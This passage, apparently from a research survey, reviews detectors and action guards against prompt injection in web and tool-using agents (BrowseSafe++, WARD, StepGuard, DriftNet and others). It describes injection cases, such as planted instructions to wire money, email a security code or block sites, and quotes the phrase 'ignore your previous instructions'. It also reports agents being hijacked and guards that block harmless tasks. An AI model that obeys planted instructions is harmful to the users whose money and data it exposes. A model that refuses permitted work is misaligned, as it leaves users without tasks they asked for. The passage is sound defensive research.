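BrowseSafe's attacks, like all those so far, came from researchers, but its pages imitate those that a commercial browser agent reads. Zhang and colleagues, from Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity, studied 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from such an agent to design 14,719 HTML samples. They then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on three-quarters of the samples. It caught 84% of attacks in the remaining quarter, with 98% precision. They also found that detectors trained without harmless lookalikes memorised the vocabulary of attacks.

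They also retrained the guard with one kind of material left out at a time, then tested it on that material. On the ordinary split, the guard's F1 was 0.905.

- **New websites:** 0.935. The researchers suggest that the ordinary test may contain unusually hard sites.
- **New types of attack:** 0.863.
- **New placements on the page:** 0.788.

This guard handled unfamiliar websites well but had trouble with attacks in unfamiliar places in the page, as other models do. Across the models Zhang and colleagues tested, average balanced accuracy was about 92% for attacks in HTML data attributes but only about 75% for attacks worked into a visible paragraph. Among the eleven attack types, the average was lowest for attacks using languages other than English, at 76%, and highest for attempts to extract the system prompt, at 85%.

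BrowseSafe++ (October 2026) replaces most of the invented attacks with real ones. It has 38,675 pairs of pages, and 32,187 of these contain an injection that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. To find them, Chen, Zhang and colleagues started from 1.15 million pages flagged by an automatic classifier or a list of suspicious phrases. Three large models then judged each page twice, and only the roughly 5% of pages with at least four of six votes for an injection went forward.

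Another model rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy but left the injection unchanged. Each attacked page has a clean copy that is identical except that it lacks the injection. Both pages come as HTML, Markdown (a simplified text version), an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers supply to screen readers) and a screenshot.

General models caught many of these attacks but raised a lot of false alarms. Of the sixteen general models that the researchers prompted to classify text, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1, about 91% in each view, but it flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but had a lower F1 of 84% to 87%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for at least a quarter of the pages.

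The researchers also trained a small detector of their own, BrowseSafe-Guard, with 0.8 billion parameters. Its loss has an extra term for each pair. If *f*(*x*⁺) is the logit for the attacked page and *f*(*x*⁻) the logit for its clean copy, the loss is

*L* = ½[CE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + CE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + *λ* log(1 + exp(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻)))

CE is the cross-entropy loss from ordinary training, *λ* sets the weight of the new term and *m* is the gap the researchers want between the two scores, here 0.5. If the attacked page's score (a logit) is 2 and its copy's is 1, the new term is 0.47 before weighting. If the scores are 2 and −2, it is 0.03. The new term depends only on the difference between the scores, so anything that raises both equally, such as the page's topic or layout, doesn't change it.

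BrowseSafe-Guard worked best on HTML, with an F1 of 98.3% and a false alarm rate of 1.4%. On Markdown and the accessibility tree, its F1 was about 93%, with false alarm rates of 7.4% and 5.8% respectively. A separate version for screenshots had an F1 of 93.3% and a false alarm rate of 6.1%. A stricter threshold lowered the false alarm rate to about 1% in all three text views. The published scores imply that BrowseSafe-Guard then catches 97% of attacks in HTML and 83% to 84% in the other two.

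Other detectors' results also varied by view, even though every view contained the full injection. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78% on its best text view to 38% on screenshots. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best text view, and 88% if an alarm in any of the three counted. But combining views this way also adds false alarms, and this model already flagged 35% of clean pages in the accessibility tree alone.

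The data cover twelve kinds of site and dozens of languages, but the researchers do not break detection scores down by either. News sites and blogs supply almost a third of the 9,175 test pairs and checkout pages only 46, so an average score is a poor guide to performance on checkout pages, where a mistake is most likely to cost money. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. Those injections could be easier to detect because their language stands out.

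Finally, Chen, Zhang and colleagues put the guard in front of an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which read the Markdown view. Against unmodified injections, the guard cut the attack success rate from 4.0% to 1.4%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed on clean pages from 97.9% to 91.2%. Against an automated attacker that could revise each injection, with up to 64 attempts, the guard reduced the share of tasks successfully attacked only from 93.6% to 84.2%.

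### How new is an "unseen" test?

Every one of these guards has a good score on something its developers call unseen, but the word covers very different tests.

| Test | New to the guard | Shared with its training |
|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard on its own test | Individual samples | Page generator, topics, styles and source of injected instructions |
| WebAgentGuard on VPI-Bench, EIA and PopUp | Sites, page design, aims and wording of attacks | Very little |
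| WARD on WARD-Test | 50 sites and 6 platforms | Method of writing injections, types of goal, kinds of page element |
| WARD on PopUp, EIA, VPI-Bench and WASP | Sites, page design, wording of attacks | Several kinds of page element |
| BrowseSafe on new placements | Position of the injection on the page | Page generator and types of attack |
| BrowseSafe-Guard on BrowseSafe++ | Individual pairs | Collection and rewriting process, period, possibly sites |

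WARD's results on outside benchmarks show why the last column matters. PopUp tests pop-ups, and WARD was trained on pop-ups. Cao and colleagues reasonably reply that their training pop-ups differ in appearance, position and wording. But when they trained the smaller model only on the imitation platforms, which have no pop-ups, its recall on PopUp was 81%, compared with 99.7% after training on both sources. When they trained it only on the real websites, without the messages and emails, its recall on VPI-Bench fell from 98.7% to 76.5%. These lower figures are still respectable, and they are probably a better guide to how WARD would handle an unfamiliar kind of page element than the 100% in the main results. However, WARD caught every attack in EIA, which uses web forms, and these are not among WARD's listed page elements.

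The test furthest from WARD's training uses text tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, instead of web pages. On 1,700 of these tasks, an attacker that revised its injections succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD and 92% against Prompt Guard. Cao and colleagues give no false-positive rate for clean texts from the same tasks, so the results can't show whether WARD recognises attacks or flags any unfamiliar input.

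BrowseSafe performed worst outside its own test. Its recall was 84% on that test and 19% on WARD-Test. Some of that drop comes from attacks that appear only in screenshots, but PopUp and VPI-Bench suggest that a text guard helps little against such attacks.

BrowseSafe++ is the most realistic of these collections because its injections are real, but it also has biases. An injection was included only if an automatic filter picked out its page and large models then recognised it, so the subtlest attacks are probably missing. The injection is also the only long passage on an attacked page that the rewriting model did not write, and the clean copy has no such passage, so a detector could learn to flag any text that the model did not write. WARD's harmless insertions address this kind of shortcut, but BrowseSafe++ has nothing equivalent in its clean copies.

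Chen, Zhang and colleagues also do not explain how they divided the pairs between training and testing. Exact repeats cannot matter much, since at least 30,552 of the 32,187 real injections are distinct. Near-copies of one template, or pages from one site, could still appear in both sets. Every real injection has a date, so a stricter test could train on the earlier months and test on the later ones. The attacks changed over that time, with the number of distinct combinations of attack type, placement and goal growing from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026.

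Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues report that Prompt Guard 2 caught 92.8% of the EIA attacks, while Cao and colleagues report 0.9%. WebAgentGuard's recall on VPI-Bench is 87.6% in the first paper and 78.1% in the second. These gaps might come from how each team extracted text from the pages or cut it to fit a short input limit, but neither paper discusses them. Neither WARD nor WebAgentGuard was tested on BrowseSafe++, so there is no common measurement on real injections either.

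Attacks that contain no explicit instructions can get past guards on familiar and unfamiliar sites alike. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2025) compared detectors for web agents and found that they detected explicit instructions with moderate to high accuracy but largely failed on attacks without them. WARD has the same weakness. In one published failure, a user wanted a list of cheap second-hand bicycles in Berlin, and the attack added a box of invented listings that looked like part of the site. The box gave the agent no instructions, and WARD passed the page. Cao and colleagues concede that a guard strict enough to catch such a box would probably also flag many legitimate pages.

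## What changes when the guard judges the agent's actions in context?

A detector is right to flag a planted instruction even if the agent ignores it. But if the software stops the task at every such alarm, the user loses tasks that the agent was doing correctly. A guard that screens actions can avoid this by judging whether the agent's next step serves the user's request or the attacker's.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes such a check, which developers can add to their agents. In its example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent proposes two calls, one to a weather service and one that wires $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The check flags the transfer because it has nothing to do with the weather. It allows actions that fit the request but are inefficient. On 1,000 synthetic traces that OpenAI created, the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, had 98.6% recall at a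 1% false positive rate (FPR). GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model, had an AUROC of 0.943 but zero recall at that FPR. The traces may be fairly easy, since in the published example an agent that should schedule a meeting also looks up bank accounts.

### Injections that the agent ignores

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how often agents act on an injection they have read. They replayed AgentDojo runs until the agent first read the injection, then ran the rest of the task several times from there. Qwen3-8B followed the injection in 42% of runs when it acted without reasoning first, and in 32% when it reasoned first ("thinking" mode). On the office workspace tasks, those rates were only 8% and 6%. A perfect detector that stopped the agent at every injection in the workspace tasks would have ended more than eleven harmless runs for each hijack it prevented.

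The researchers also asked how much of the outcome is settled at the moment of reading. Write *p*(*s*) for the chance that the agent follows the injection from starting point *s*, and *ȳ* for the overall rate. The share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed is

*V* = Var(*p*(*s*)) / (*ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*))

*V* would be 1 if half the starting points always led to a hijack and the other half never did, and 0 if every starting point led to one half the time. For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 without thinking and 0.62 with it. So in thinking mode, more than a third of the variation arose after the agent had read the injection, and no check on the observation could have predicted it. The share differs a lot between models, and was 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on banking tasks with thinking on.

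The agent's reasoning gives some warning of a hijack, but an agent can notice an injection without deciding to follow it. In banking runs where either outcome was possible, the agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs that ended in a hijack and in nearly half of those that did not.

The tool call itself is much better evidence. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 separated hijacked calls from legitimate ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, although Jia and colleagues did not tell them which instruction the attacker had planted. GPT-4o did far worse because it often could not tell a planted call from a requested one, so this kind of judgement takes a capable model. However, checking the call gives no advance warning, because the agent has already settled on the wrong action by then. The guard can still prevent the harm if it holds every call until it has checked it.

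### StepGuard and its training data

StepGuard, the 4-billion-parameter guard by Zheng and colleagues, judges each call in context before it runs. Its input and output are

(*Ŷ*, *B̂*, *R̂*, *Ŝ*) = *G*(*u*, *T*, *H*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *u* is the user's request, *T* the descriptions of the available tools, *H*ₜ the earlier actions and observations, and *a*ₜ the candidate action. *Ŷ* is the guard's verdict, safe or unsafe. *B̂* indicates whether the context contains a source of risk, and *R̂* is the type of that source. *Ŝ* is the step the guard flags as unsafe when it audits a finished trajectory.

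Two published cases show why a guard needs to output its verdict and the risk source separately. In the first, a user asks an agent to read a tweet, which contains an instruction to block Amazon, PayPal and two other sites in a company's network security system. The agent proposes to block them. StepGuard classified this as unsafe and located the fault at the second step, where the agent acted, instead of the first, where it read the tweet. In the second case, the request itself includes an order to publish an unsupported fraud allegation about Tesla, but the agent publishes only a verified trading signal. StepGuard flagged a malicious instruction and still classified the agent's behaviour as safe.

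To learn this distinction, a guard needs examples in which the context stays the same and the action changes. Zheng and colleagues built a data generator, StepGen, to produce them. It picks a type of risk, a way for the agent to fail, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. A language model, GLM-5.1, then writes a plan and marks one action as the first unsafe decision, called the anchor. The model plays out the plan, simulating the agent and most of the tools, and places the injection where the agent will read it before reaching the anchor.

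The generator next keeps everything before the anchor and regenerates the rest:

*τ*ᵐ = *τ*ᵁ(before *i*\*) ∘ ReRoll(*P*(from *i*\*), *m*)

*τ*ᵁ is the unsafe trajectory, *i*\* the anchor, *P* the plan and *m* one of two safe ways to continue. The symbol ∘ joins the old beginning to the new ending. A fourth trajectory, generated separately, uses the same tools for a harmless task. For the appointments example, a group might look like this:

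| Trajectory | What the agent does | Injection in the history? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Emails the security code to the attacker | Yes |
| Refuse | Declines, gives a reason and usually stops | Yes |
| Aware | Points out the risk and goes on to count the appointments | Yes |
| Benign reuse | Emails the day's agenda to a colleague at the user's request | No |

A guard that flagged every history containing an injection would misjudge the second and third trajectories, and one that treated the email tool as a warning sign would misjudge the fourth.

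Automatic rules and a scoring model together rejected 69% of a batch of 5,250 generated groups on indirect injection for poor quality. The final training set has 7,000 examples, half of them safe. GLM-5.1 also labelled the steps and scored their quality, so the guard could learn that model's blind spots without anyone noticing.

Two experiments tested the design of the training data while holding the number of examples constant. Adding labels for partly completed histories raised average accuracy from 80.4% to 83.8% on three benchmarks of finished trajectories. Adding the benign reuse examples raised F1 from 69.2% to 75.2% on a step-level test made from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which users ask agents to do harmful things.

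### Guards that block too much or too little

An action guard can make many mistakes in one direction and few in the other. Zheng and colleagues compared four models on safe and unsafe steps separately:

| Model | Accuracy on safe steps | Accuracy on unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 98.8% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 42.3% | 96.4% |
| TS-Guard | 94.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, no guard training | 98.9% | 22.2% |

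AgentDoG flagged almost three in four harmless steps, which is severe over-defence. Qwen3-4B, the general model StepGuard starts from, had the opposite bias and passed almost four in five unsafe steps. TS-Guard, by Mou and colleagues, had the same bias as Qwen3-4B, but a much weaker one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AgentDoG, which was built to judge whole trajectories. Its average accuracy was 74.1% on trajectories and 52.5% on single steps.

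Outside researchers found similar biases when they ran eleven guards on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026, *ToolRosetta*). AgentDoG caught almost every unsafe step but flagged 63% of the harmless ones. Safiron, a guard designed to check plans, caught only 31% of unsafe steps. StepGuard did well, catching 99% of unsafe steps and flagging 4% of harmless ones. On steps from AgentHarm, it caught 83% of unsafe steps and flagged 32% of harmless ones.

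Under-defence is easy to overlook if a report gives only precision. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a guard called DeAction was right in 82% of the cases it labelled unsafe but found only 21% of the unsafe actions.

### Correcting the bias during training

StepGuard's training had two stages. The model first learned from 3,000 StepGen examples with explanations written by GPT-5.4. After this stage it leaned towards over-defence, with 69.3% accuracy on safe examples and 91.1% on unsafe ones. The second stage used 4,000 further examples and Balance-GRPO, a variant of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method also used to train WebAgentGuard.

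The guard writes eight responses to each example. A response earns 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 if it also names the right type of risk. A wrong verdict earns nothing. As in ordinary GRPO, each reward becomes an advantage *A* by comparison with the other seven. Balance-GRPO then multiplies the advantage by two weights:

*A*′ = *c* · *ω* · *A*

The first weight, *c*, makes up for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. It is |*B*| / (2*n*), where |*B*| is the size of the batch and *n* the number of examples in the class, within set limits. The second weight depends on the guard's current errors. Let Δ be its accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, measured relative to a target gap. Then

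*ω* = 1 + *λ* max(−Δ, 0) for a safe example

*ω* = 1 + *λ* max(Δ, 0) for an unsafe example

with *λ* = 2. Gaps within 0.02 of the target have no effect, and the weights stay between 0.75 and 1.5.

In an invented batch of 64 examples, half are safe and half are unsafe, so *c* is 1 for both classes. The guard correctly classifies 72% of the safe examples and 90% of the unsafe ones. With a target gap of zero, Δ is −0.18, so *ω* is 1 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.36 for safe examples and 1 for unsafe ones.

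In one of the safe examples, an agent has read the planted invitation and is correctly counting appointments. Suppose the rewards for the guard's eight responses have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.41.

| Response | Number | Reward | *A* | *A*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, names indirect injection | 4 | 1 | +0.90 | +1.23 |
| Safe, names the wrong risk | 2 | 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
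| Unsafe (a false alarm) | 2 | 0 | −1.51 | −2.05 |

Training makes the first response more likely and the other two less likely. An unsafe example with the same rewards would use the values in the *A* column unchanged, so this update discourages a false alarm 36% more strongly than it would discourage a missed attack. If the guard later became less accurate on unsafe examples, those examples would get the extra weight instead.

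Zheng and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones:

| Training after the first stage | Overall accuracy | Safe examples | Unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 81.5% | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| More safe examples (70:30) | 81.4% | 84.5% | 76.2% |
| GRPO with fixed weights (1.5 safe, 0.5 unsafe) | 81.8% | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Balance-GRPO | 82.2% | 78.4% | 86.4% |

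Overall accuracy barely differs among the last four rows, but the guards make different kinds of mistakes. The fixed corrections overshot, and the resulting guard missed almost a quarter of unsafe examples. Balance-GRPO left a gap of about the same size, 8 points, but in the other direction, so its guard still raises false alarms more often than it misses unsafe examples. Whether that is preferable depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm.

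Training the guard with Balance-GRPO instead of ordinary GRPO made more difference when the guard screened a working agent. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 90.7% of its tasks instead of 85.3%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks, it completed 66.7% instead of 60.0%. The attack success rate also rose by 0.3 points on each benchmark.

### Unfamiliar risks, formats and tasks

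To test StepGuard on unfamiliar risks, Zheng and colleagues trained a version on only two of eight risk sources, indirect injection and malicious user requests. They tested it on the other six, which include malicious tools and corrupted tool feedback. It was 74.9% accurate, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the untrained model. Its accuracy on the two sources it had trained on was only slightly higher, at 76.3%.

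This suggests that the guard learned something more general than how to spot two kinds of attack. But the test examples came from ATBench, a collection of finished trajectories that shares several authors with StepGuard. StepGen also follows ATBench in choosing tools and types of risk, so much about the examples was familiar to the guard even though the risks were new. The experiment used only the first training stage and did not test the guard's checks on single actions.

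A smaller test used 100 traces from an NVIDIA dataset that was further from the training data. The researchers labelled the traces by hand. StepGuard classified 82 correctly, compared with 56 for TS-Guard and 57 for AgentDoG. Of the 50 safe traces, 25 contained an attack that had not led to unsafe behaviour. StepGuard wrongly flagged 12 of the 50.

The format of an action can also be unfamiliar. Coding agents often act by writing a shell command instead of filling in a tool's named fields. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote each AgentDojo action as a shell command with the same effect. The false-positive rates of four specialised guards rose by 21 to 47 points, with TS-Guard's rising from 7.8% to 29%. StepGuard's rose by only 0.3 points, but the comparison included only five specialised guards, so the researchers could not say which property protected it. For commands as simple as these,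 operators can avoid the problem with a short program that converts them back to ordinary tool calls before the guard checks them.

The same researchers removed the agent's stated reasons for each action. In StepGuard's Refuse and Aware examples, the agents write that they have spotted the risk, so the guard could have learned to rely on such statements. On AgentDojo, however, removing the reasons changed essentially none of StepGuard's verdicts, while AgentDoG's false-positive rate rose by 12 points.

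Finally, Zheng and colleagues attached several guards to the same agent, built on Qwen3.6-35B. When a guard blocked a call, the software sent the agent feedback so it could try something else. The AgentHarm columns show how many harmless requests the agent completed and how far it carried out harmful ones.

| Guard | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentHarm harmless tasks | AgentHarm malicious score |
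|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 25.1% | 73.3% | 21.2% | 70.9% | 22.8 |
| StepGuard | 90.7% | 1.2% | 66.7% | 9.3% | 52.8% | 3.4 |
| TS-Guard | 92.8% | 6.2% | 70.0% | 13.8% | 58.4% | 5.4 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 85.3% | 18.1% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 18.7% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | 12.3% | 70.0% | 15.7% | 67.3% | 14.0 |

On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped nearly all attacks with no visible downside for the user. It took 0.6 seconds per call, about 7% of the total time for a task. AgentDyn was harder because some of the third-party instructions in its tasks are helpful, so an action that follows one may be exactly what the user needs. StepGuard let more attacks through there and reduced the agent's utility by 6.6 points.

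The guards interfered most with harmless tasks on AgentHarm. StepGuard cut the malicious score by 85%, but the agent also completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks. ShieldAgent blocked even more harmful behaviour, but the agent finished fewer than one in five harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, ShieldAgent stopped fewer than a third of attacks, which is surprising because it was 96% accurate on unsafe steps in the earlier comparison. This suggests that a guard's score on isolated steps is a weak guide to how well it will work in a running system.

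Zheng and colleagues read all 307 false alarms that StepGuard still raised in their tests on recorded examples. They found that 44% involved a harmless use of a sensitive tool, and that in another 26% the context was suspicious but the agent had handled it safely. StepGuard therefore still mistakes some attempted attacks for successful ones, although training on matched histories has made this less common.

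### Labelling every step

A verdict of safe or unsafe does not tell an operator where an attack entered or which actions to undo. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, published a dataset with more detailed labels. It has 12,536 synthetic trajectories from email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. Each of the 71,024 steps is benign (B), an injection point (I), hijacked (H) or a failed injection (F). The labels can occur only in certain orders:

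| Trajectory | Example of its labels | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | B B I H H | The agent serves the attacker to the end |
| Partial hijack | B I H B B | The agent complies briefly, then recovers |
| Delayed execution | B I B H B | The agent acts on the injection later |
| Resisted attack | B F B B | The agent reads the injection and refuses |
| Harmless | B B B B | There is no attack |

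The labels I and F both mark the step where the agent reads an injection. The correct label depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a guard cannot assign it reliably until it has seen later steps.

The 1,500 resisted attacks test whether a guard mistakes an attempted attack for a successful one. Another 1,500 trajectories are hard negatives, which are harmless but resemble attacks. In one, an email asks the recipient to forward a document to an audit address for approval. The address belongs to the user's own company, and everything the agent does matches the user's request. In a real attack from the same dataset, a loan-fee lookup returns a similar demand with an address outside the bank, and the agent adds that address as a beneficiary. The two demands are worded alike, but a guard can tell them apart by checking the list of the user's contacts that comes with each trajectory.

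Language models can miss this difference even when given the whole record. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B, which had generated the data, to review every trajectory. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because they contained suspicious content. In a manual audit of 1,200 trajectories from all categories, 99.6% were correctly labelled.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small detector on this dataset. A fixed encoder turns each step's tool, reasoning, arguments and observation into 768 numbers. The detector adds four more that record whether the agent's arguments contain email addresses or links, and whether these lie outside the user's known organisation and contacts. A network with 1.8 million parameters then processes the steps together. One output predicts whether the agent was hijacked, and another labels every step. Failed injections make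 up 2% of steps, so the loss weights errors on them about 35 times as heavily as errors on benign steps.

The researchers tested DriftNet on 1,722 trajectories whose task templates did not appear in training. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on six surface features, such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients.

| Trajectories | Flagged by the simple classifier | Flagged by DriftNet |
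|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (775) | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary harmless tasks (525) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Resisted attacks (218) | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negatives (204) | 8.3% | 2.9% |

The simple classifier flagged attacks the agent had resisted nearly twice as often as ordinary tasks, because the attack text was still present. It caught most full hijacks but only 11% of partial ones, while DriftNet caught 99% of the partial ones. DriftNet also found the exact injection point in 98.7% of successful attacks. It missed twelve attacks altogether, but in nine of those the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction, so those misses may be due to faulty data.

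DriftNet reads finished logs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running it on growing logs as a live monitor, but they have not tested this. They also acknowledge that one model wrote every trajectory, that no trajectory is longer than 11 steps, and that the results do not cover real agents or attackers who know about the detector.

A flaw in how the data was generated makes the scores harder to interpret. In four of the five domains, most of the fictional users appear in only one category of trajectory. Looking up which category a user belonged to in training gives 86.9% accuracy on the test for hijacks, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. DriftNet's encoder reads names and addresses, so it could exploit this. The researchers reply that a user's identity cannot reveal which step was hijacked. But it could help to separate I from F, because that choice depends on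 the category of the whole trajectory.

The perfect score on resisted attacks deserves particular caution because these cases may be easy to recognize. The agents' thoughts average 79 characters across the dataset, but the thought in which an agent resists an attack averages 54 words and gives a specific reason. The injections in resisted attacks also came from a separate prompt, so their style may differ from that of successful injections. When real agents resisted attacks in the banking runs that Jia and colleagues studied, they did so without discussing the injection more than half the time. DriftNet has no test on agents that silently ignore an attack.

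## Does a detector that scores well on one benchmark work on another agent's tool outputs?

Someone choosing a detector for an agent usually has little to go on except published scores. Many of those scores come from tests on chatbot prompts or documents with attacks inserted, but the detector will have to screen calendar entries, bank records and confirmation messages. In October 2026, Liu published results for fifteen downloadable detectors, from the DeBERTa classifiers of 2023 to the agent detectors of 2026, on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench and on documents from BIPIA. Good scores on one kind of text often did not predict good performance on another. PIGuard had the best score on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), but it caught 2.1% on AgentDojo.

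### Outputs with known labels

Measuring false alarms requires outputs known to be harmless. AgentDojo comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 user tasks, so Liu ran those calls directly, without a language model, and recorded every output in the format an agent would receive. In the appointments example, this would mean calling the calendar with the right date and saving the reply. Nobody had planted anything in the simulated accounts, so all 339 outputs are harmless. The same method gave 1,533 harmless outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks.

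To get injected outputs, Liu placed an attack in every field that an outsider could write to and ran the same calls again. If *o*ᵢ is the output of call *i* in the clean run and *o*ᵢ′ is its output in the attacked run, the label is

*y*ᵢ = 1 if *o*ᵢ′ ≠ *o*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The calls are the same in both runs and no model makes any choices, so any difference between the outputs must come from the planted text. Liu first tried searching each output for the attack's text, but AgentDojo formats its outputs as YAML, a layout of field names and values, and splits long text across lines. The search therefore missed one attack entirely and labelled every output that contained it as harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

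The main AgentDojo test uses three of the benchmark's own attack templates and has 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no field for an attacker to write in, so Liu added the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller might control. This gave 584 injected outputs to compare with all 1,533 clean ones. For BIPIA, he inserted attacks into emails, tables and programming answers, which gave 2,435 injected documents to compare with 1,200 harmless ones.

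The AgentDojo set has 1,017 items, but they come from only 339 outputs, each used with three templates. The 585 harmless items must therefore be 195 outputs counted three times. At a 1% FPR, a detector may flag only about two of those 195 outputs, so one or two unusual ones can move the threshold a long way. This happened to one of the language models that Liu used as judges, whose recall was 55.3% with a 95% interval of 27% to 75%.

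Those 195 outputs are also the easier ones, because they contain no text from outsiders. The comparison leaves out the clean versions of the other 144. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 20.0% of the 195 but 29.5% of all 339, which implies that it flagged about 42% of the 144, even though none contained an attack. Its recall of 2.1% at a nominal 1% FPR is therefore, if anything, too high.

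### How the rankings change

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. FPR and blocked tasks are measured at the default threshold of 0.5. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags at least one harmless output. Recall is measured at the threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the same benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | AgentDojo FPR | AgentDojo blocked tasks | AgentDojo recall | τ-bench FPR | τ-bench blocked tasks | τ-bench recall | BIPIA recall |
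|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 11.0 | 20.9 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 66.9 | 80.3 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 46.2 | 67.7 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
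| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender did well on both AgentDojo and τ-bench with almost no false alarms, yet Wolf Defender caught only 3.5% of the attacks in BIPIA. Prismor did better than Sheltron on AgentDojo but worse on τ-bench. Liu attributes Prismor's results to its training on two collections of injected prompts. AgentDojo's attacks resemble those prompts, with phrases like "ignore your previous instructions", while the attacks in τ-bench's product names and BIPIA's documents do not.

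To compare whole rankings, Liu used Kendall's rank correlation. Statisticians usually write it as τ, but *K* avoids confusion with the benchmark:

*K* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

*C* is the number of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order, and *D* is the number they rank in opposite orders. Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs. *K* is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

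The rank correlation *K* between detectors' recall at 1% FPR on BIPIA and on AgentDojo was 0.01. The published scores put 53 pairs of detectors in the same order on both benchmarks and 52 in opposite orders, so BIPIA predicted which of two detectors would do better on AgentDojo about as well as chance. *K* was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (67 pairs against 38), and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only fifteen detectors, the data cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

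Changing only the attack wording made much less difference. Liu ran a second AgentDojo test with five other attack templates in the same tool outputs, and most detectors' recall changed by less than ten points. In his figures, 97 of the 105 pairs of detectors rank in the same order on both tests. This was a mild test of new attacks, because two of the five templates are variants of an old one and the attackers' goals did not change. The result still suggests that moving to another agent's outputs changes the ranking more than rewording the attack does.

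At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 73.1% of AgentDojo's injected outputs and about 42% of the same outputs when they were clean. It gave some ordinary outputs very high scores. One AgentDojo tool returns only a message that the user's password has been updated, and PIGuard scored this 1.00. A threshold high enough to let such messages through also lets nearly every attack through. This problem is hard to see from PIGuard's AUROC of 0.83 on AgentDojo. Akinrele and Gowda found the same pattern in their own tests, where several models with good overall ranking scores became nearly useless at thresholds that allowed few false alarms.

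ProtectAI v2 failed differently on BIPIA. Its AUROC there was 0.32, which is worse than guessing, so changing the threshold would not help much.

### False alarms are more predictable

The ranking by false-positive rate at the default threshold was much more stable. *K* between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67, so roughly five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both benchmarks. A correlation this strong would very rarely occur by chance. A detector that raises more false alarms than its competitors on one agent's tool outputs will probably do so on another's.

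False alarm rates still varied between benchmarks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 11.0% on τ-bench, while Prismor flagged 6.5% and 46.2%. An operator could use one benchmark to rule out the worst detectors but not to predict how many tasks the chosen one will block.

False alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to the rates on tool outputs, which could be much higher or much lower. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of a sample of web pages and 1.2% of a sample of business emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the tool outputs on the two benchmarks. Qualifire Sentinel, a detector from 2025, flagged 18.2% of a mixture of web pages, emails and software documentation, but less than 1% of the tool outputs on either benchmark. An operator can measure false alarms without any attacks, and a few hundred harmless outputs from the operator's own tools would be enough for a first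 estimate.

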